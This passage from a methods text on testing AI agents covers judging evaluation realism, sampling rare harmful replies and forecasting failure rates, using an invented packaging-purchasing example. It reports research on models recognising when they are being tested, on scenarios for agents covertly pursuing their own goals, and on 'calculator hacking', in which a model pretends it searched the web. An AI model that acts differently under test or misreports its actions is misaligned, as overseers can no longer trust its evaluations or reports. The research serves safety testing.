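*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used the tested model to judge whether an audit transcript or a real one was more convincing. GPT-5.5 chose the transcript from a standard audit in 1 per cent of comparisons, Opus 4.8 in 2 per cent, Sonnet 4.6 in 10 per cent and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 14 per cent. In a separate experiment, the smaller Haiku 4.5 chose it in 66 per cent. A rate well above 50 per cent means that the judge found invented transcripts more convincing than real ones, so it is not a sign of exceptional realism. Ahlqvist and colleagues caution that they did not validate these judgements against people's.

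An unrealistic test can also change the result. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9 per cent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test, mostly because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.38 per cent of real conversations. If the buyers in the packaging market can recognise a simulation, they may handle a false invoice differently than they would at work.

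### Asking people or a model judge

A person who has bought packaging for ten years knows things about false invoices that no scoring model captures. The tester should ask such a buyer whether the event would happen, because experience of the trade should help with that judgement. Asking whether a person or a model wrote the messages is less useful. In *PersonaFactory* (2026), people who were asked this about chat messages were right 55.3 per cent of the time, which is close to guessing.

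*Reading Between The Lines* (2026) used a good design to test simulated witnesses. Legal experts saw the background to a case, the preceding testimony, the lawyer's next four questions and two sets of answers, one real and one generated, in random order and labelled only A and B. Because each set had four answers, the experts could judge whether a witness stayed consistent as well as whether each reply sounded natural. A tester could show buyers a real morning and a simulated one in the same way, with the same messages leading up to both.

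Rating by people is slow, so testers often use a language model for most of it. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), workers rated 450 of 8,356 invented scenarios about the risks of AI agents in their own jobs, and a model rated all of them. The average plausibility rating was 4.03 out of 5 from the workers and 4.81 from the model, which is so near the maximum that the model's ratings do little to distinguish scenarios. A second model agreed with the first on 98.9 per cent of a sample about whether plausibility was positive, neutral or negative. This is weak evidence that the ratings are right, because two models that rate nearly everything as plausible will agree even when they are wrong.

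Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *SchemeArena*, had Qwen3-32B rate 200 of their 400 scenarios for testing whether agents covertly pursue goals of their own. The average was 3.21 on a scale from 1 (not realistic) to 4 (highly realistic). People rated 40 scenarios on the same questions. Averaging the people's answers within each part of the scenario gives this comparison:

| Part of the scenario | Model | People |
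|---|---|---|
| Environment | 3.11 | 3.81 |
| Long-term goal | 3.10 | 3.41 |
| Agent's role | 3.20 | 3.31 |
| Short-term task | 3.43 | 3.14 |
| Tool use | 3.13 | 2.90 |

Ruan and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as consistent, and the overall averages are close. But the model gave its highest mark to the short-term task, which people placed fourth. People gave their lowest mark for any question, 2.70, to whether the agent could solve that task with the tools it had. This is a serious weakness in a stress test, because failing at an impossible task does not show a fault in the system, just as failing to avoid a car that swerves at the last moment does not show a fault in the driver. Qwen3-32B was also one of the three models that wrote the scenarios, and models tend to rate their own output too highly.

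A judge's answers should also stay consistent when the scenario changes slightly. *A Tool for Benchmarking Large Language Models' Robustness in Assessing the Realism* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents DriveRLR, which tests this. The tool slightly changes a simulated drive, for example by shifting another vehicle's position by 1 per cent, then describes each version in words and asks a model several times whether that version is realistic. The robustness score runs from −5 to 20, with higher scores for steadier and more confident answers.

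| Result | GPT-5 | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Small 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in recognising realistic scenarios | 61.27% | 79.73% | 73.64% |
| Robustness, all scenarios | 10.74 | 12.37 | 12.90 |
| Robustness, first road | 16.87 | 11.75 | 17.05 |
| Robustness, third road | 7.16 | 11.76 | 13.19 |
| Robustness, rainy night | 8.66 | 12.75 | 13.14 |

GPT-5's score more than halved between the first road and the third, so a judge that works for one kind of scenario may be unreliable for another. The success rates are also hard to interpret because Wu and colleagues treat every scenario as realistic, so a judge that always answered "realistic" would score 100 per cent. A tester should include disturbances known to be impossible, as in the mixing test, and count how many the judge accepts.

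The order of the options also affects the judgment, so each pair needs judging in both orders. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, audit transcripts won 30 to 43 percentage points more often when Sonnet 4.5 saw them second rather than first. For Opus 4.5, the difference was 7 to 9 points.

The tester cannot check a failure with the same judge that guided the search, because the search will already have exploited that judge's mistakes. The tester can use an independent judge's ratings to discard implausible failures, but not to rank the rest by likelihood, because the ratings barely separate rare events from extremely rare ones.

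### From one failure to a failure rate

A failure that passes every check still has only its own probability. The failure rate covers all the ways to fail:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_x p(x)\, f(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of disturbance $x$ and $f(x)$ is the chance that the system fails when $x$ happens. If the system always responds to a disturbance in the same way, $f(x)$ is either 0 or 1. A language-model agent that samples its replies can have any value in between.

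In this invented example for the packaging market, at most one of the disturbances happens each morning.

| Disturbance | $p(x)$ per morning | $f(x)$ | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| False invoice below the approval limit | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.0006 |
| Four sellers withdraw their quotes | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Delivery five days late | 0.015 | 0.01 | 0.00015 |
| Each of 400 rarer disturbances | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

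The false invoice is the most likely failure, 60 times as likely as any of the 400 rarer ones. But those 400 together contribute 0.004 to the total failure probability of 0.00525 per morning, or about one failure every 190 mornings. Fixing the false invoice completely would therefore prevent only 11 per cent of failures, and using its probability alone as the failure rate would give an estimate of one failure every 1,667 mornings.

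ARC, the research organisation that produced Wu and Hilton's work on rare outputs, notes that the inputs to such a calculation can come from another generative model, as they do here.

### Measuring the chance of failure under one disturbance

Replaying a disturbance once gives very little information about $f(x)$. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests, worded plainly with no attempt to trick the models. For each request, they compared a single reply, generated by choosing the most likely token at each step, with 10,000 replies sampled at $T = 1$. The table gives the share of requests that drew at least one harmful reply.

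| Model | Single reply | 10,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The figures for 10,000 replies depend heavily on the model that judged them. If it wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 harmless replies, those errors alone would make 63 per cent of requests appear to have drawn a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes. A tester who replays a disturbance thousands of times should read the replies counted as failures, at least when there are few of them.

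Sampling 10,000 replies to every disturbance takes a lot of compute. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to match these brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would usually include no harmful reply. The method requires access to the tested model's weights.

They also had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Harmless rewording shifted the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Llama 3.1 8B had a probability of $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ with the original wording and 0.28 with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical shift, but the average matters for a failure rate, and one bad wording can dominate it. For an event class $k$,

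$$f(k) = \sum_{w \in k} P(w \mid k)\, f(w).$$

If the 25 rewordings were equally likely and only the worst one ever drew a harmful reply, $f(k)$ would be $0.28/25 = 0.011$. An estimate based only on the original wording, however precisely measured, would be too low by a factor of about 86,000. Replaying many wordings a few times each is therefore better than replaying one wording thousands of times.

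### Forecasting from a small test to heavy use

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from far more queries than they test. They measure $f$ for each query in a small sample, rank the results and extrapolate from the ten highest. They convert each value to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log f)$. If $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, then for many distributions its largest values approximately follow a straight line,

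$$\log \tfrac{1}{n} = a\,\psi_n + b,$$

and the ten points determine $a$ and $b$.

Suppose one query in 100 has an $f$ above $10^{-6}$, and one in 1,000 has an $f$ above $10^{-4}$. This tenfold increase in $n$ reduces $-\log f$ by a third, and on the fitted line each further tenfold increase does the same. One query in 10,000 should therefore have an $f$ above 0.002, and one in 100,000 an $f$ above 0.017. A test of 1,000 queries would probably contain no query with an $f$ above 0.002.

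Of the misuse forecasts made from 900 queries, 86 per cent were within a factor of ten of the true highest $f$ among 90,000 queries. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72 per cent were within a factor of ten. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which leaves out other wordings of the same answer. The forecasts also depend on only ten queries, so a different sample could change them considerably.

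Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure among $n$ queries with one reply each:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1 - f(x_i)\big).$$

The chance of at least one failure can be high even when no single query is likely to cause one. It is 95 per cent for 300,000 queries that each have an $f$ of one in 100,000. For the buyers, whose overall failure rate is 0.00525 per morning, it is 73 per cent over 250 mornings.

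The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as the queries the model receives in use. The failures an adaptive stress test returns do not meet this condition, because the search selected them. Jones and colleagues note that optimisation can find behaviour too rare ever to occur in practice. A tester who wants a forecast needs a separate random sample from the disturbance model.

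### Estimating rates through an API

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates rare-event rates for models accessible only through prompts. A small surrogate model defines the distribution of prompts. The method, RareTrap, draws a random vector, converts it into 40 of the surrogate's tokens and sends the resulting text to the tested model. One of the failures studied was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens.

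RareTrap reaches rare failures in stages. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, a tenth of the first 1,000 prompts drew replies of at least 878 tokens. The method generated new prompts near those, keeping only the ones that also passed 878 tokens, and a tenth of the resulting set reached 1,719. A tenth of the next set reached 8,118, and about a third of the last reached 20,000. The estimate is the product of these shares,

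$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.335 = 0.000335,$$

and took 3,700 prompts. The same number of independent prompts would have produced one such reply on average, too few for a useful estimate. GPT-5.4, at its highest reasoning effort, had a rate of 0.013. In four cases with open models, the average of five runs agreed with direct sampling.

A tester could use the same staged approach in the packaging market, measuring the number of days until a factory runs out. But the estimated probability depends on where the prompts come from. When Eshra and colleagues changed the surrogate, some estimates changed by up to a factor of 100. Nemotron Nano 9B produced overlong replies to 54.5 per cent of prompts built from its own tokens, but to 0.93 per cent of those built from Qwen3-0.6B's. Eshra and colleagues present their figures as reference measures for comparing models, not estimates of how common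 the behaviour is in use.

### The disturbance model still sets the rate

All these methods improve the estimate of $f(x)$ or reduce the work needed to add up rare failures, but none corrects $p(x)$. In the packaging example, if a language model supplied the probabilities of the 400 rarer disturbances and overstated each by a factor of ten, the true failure rate would be 0.00165, less than a third of the estimate. More replays would not reveal the error, because they measure only what happens after a disturbance.

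Williams and colleagues sample real conversations instead of modelling $p(x)$. They keep each conversation up to one of the user's messages, have a new model write the next reply, and count how often it misbehaves. They use this frequency to forecast the rate after release. Across three GPT-5-series releases, most forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were within a factor of two to five of the rates that OpenAI later measured.

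The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was 21-fold, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the observed rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulation and the live service, not from changes in what users wrote. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold, so estimating how often a failure would occur requires an accurate simulator as well as accurate disturbances.

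A sample of real conversations can also miss the rare failures that a stress test looks for. Williams and colleagues point out that a failure occurring once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million. They suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it afterwards, which still requires knowing how common those conversations are. For disturbances that nobody has recorded, the tester has only a modelled probability, and should give the failure rate as a range that reflects the uncertainty in that probability.

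### What to report

A reader cannot interpret or reproduce a likelihood without knowing how the tester computed it, so the report on a most likely failure should state at least the following. The example entries are invented and describe the false invoice.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Scoring model | An 8-billion-parameter base model, with its exact version |
| Scoring prompt | The full text: an order log with the date, stock levels, open quotes and earlier messages |
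| Temperature | 1, without truncation; simulated agents at their own settings |
| Normalisation | Event classes that add up to one each morning; no division by length |
| Calibration data | 2,000 mornings of company records, of which 100 had a false invoice |
| Spread across models | −7.4 to −7.9 nats over three model families |

The entry for calibration data should also list the probabilities that are not based on any records. The report should list any failures the tester dropped because the models disagreed about them, as with the hacked account, and give their ranges.

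A report should list the probability of the failure and the failure rate on separate lines, each with its unit. For the false invoice, the spread of scores gives a probability of 0.0004 to 0.0006 per morning. The estimated failure rate is 0.00525 per morning, of which 0.004 comes from rare disturbances whose probabilities a language model supplied. The report should also give the number of replays behind each $f(x)$ and the number of different wordings they covered.
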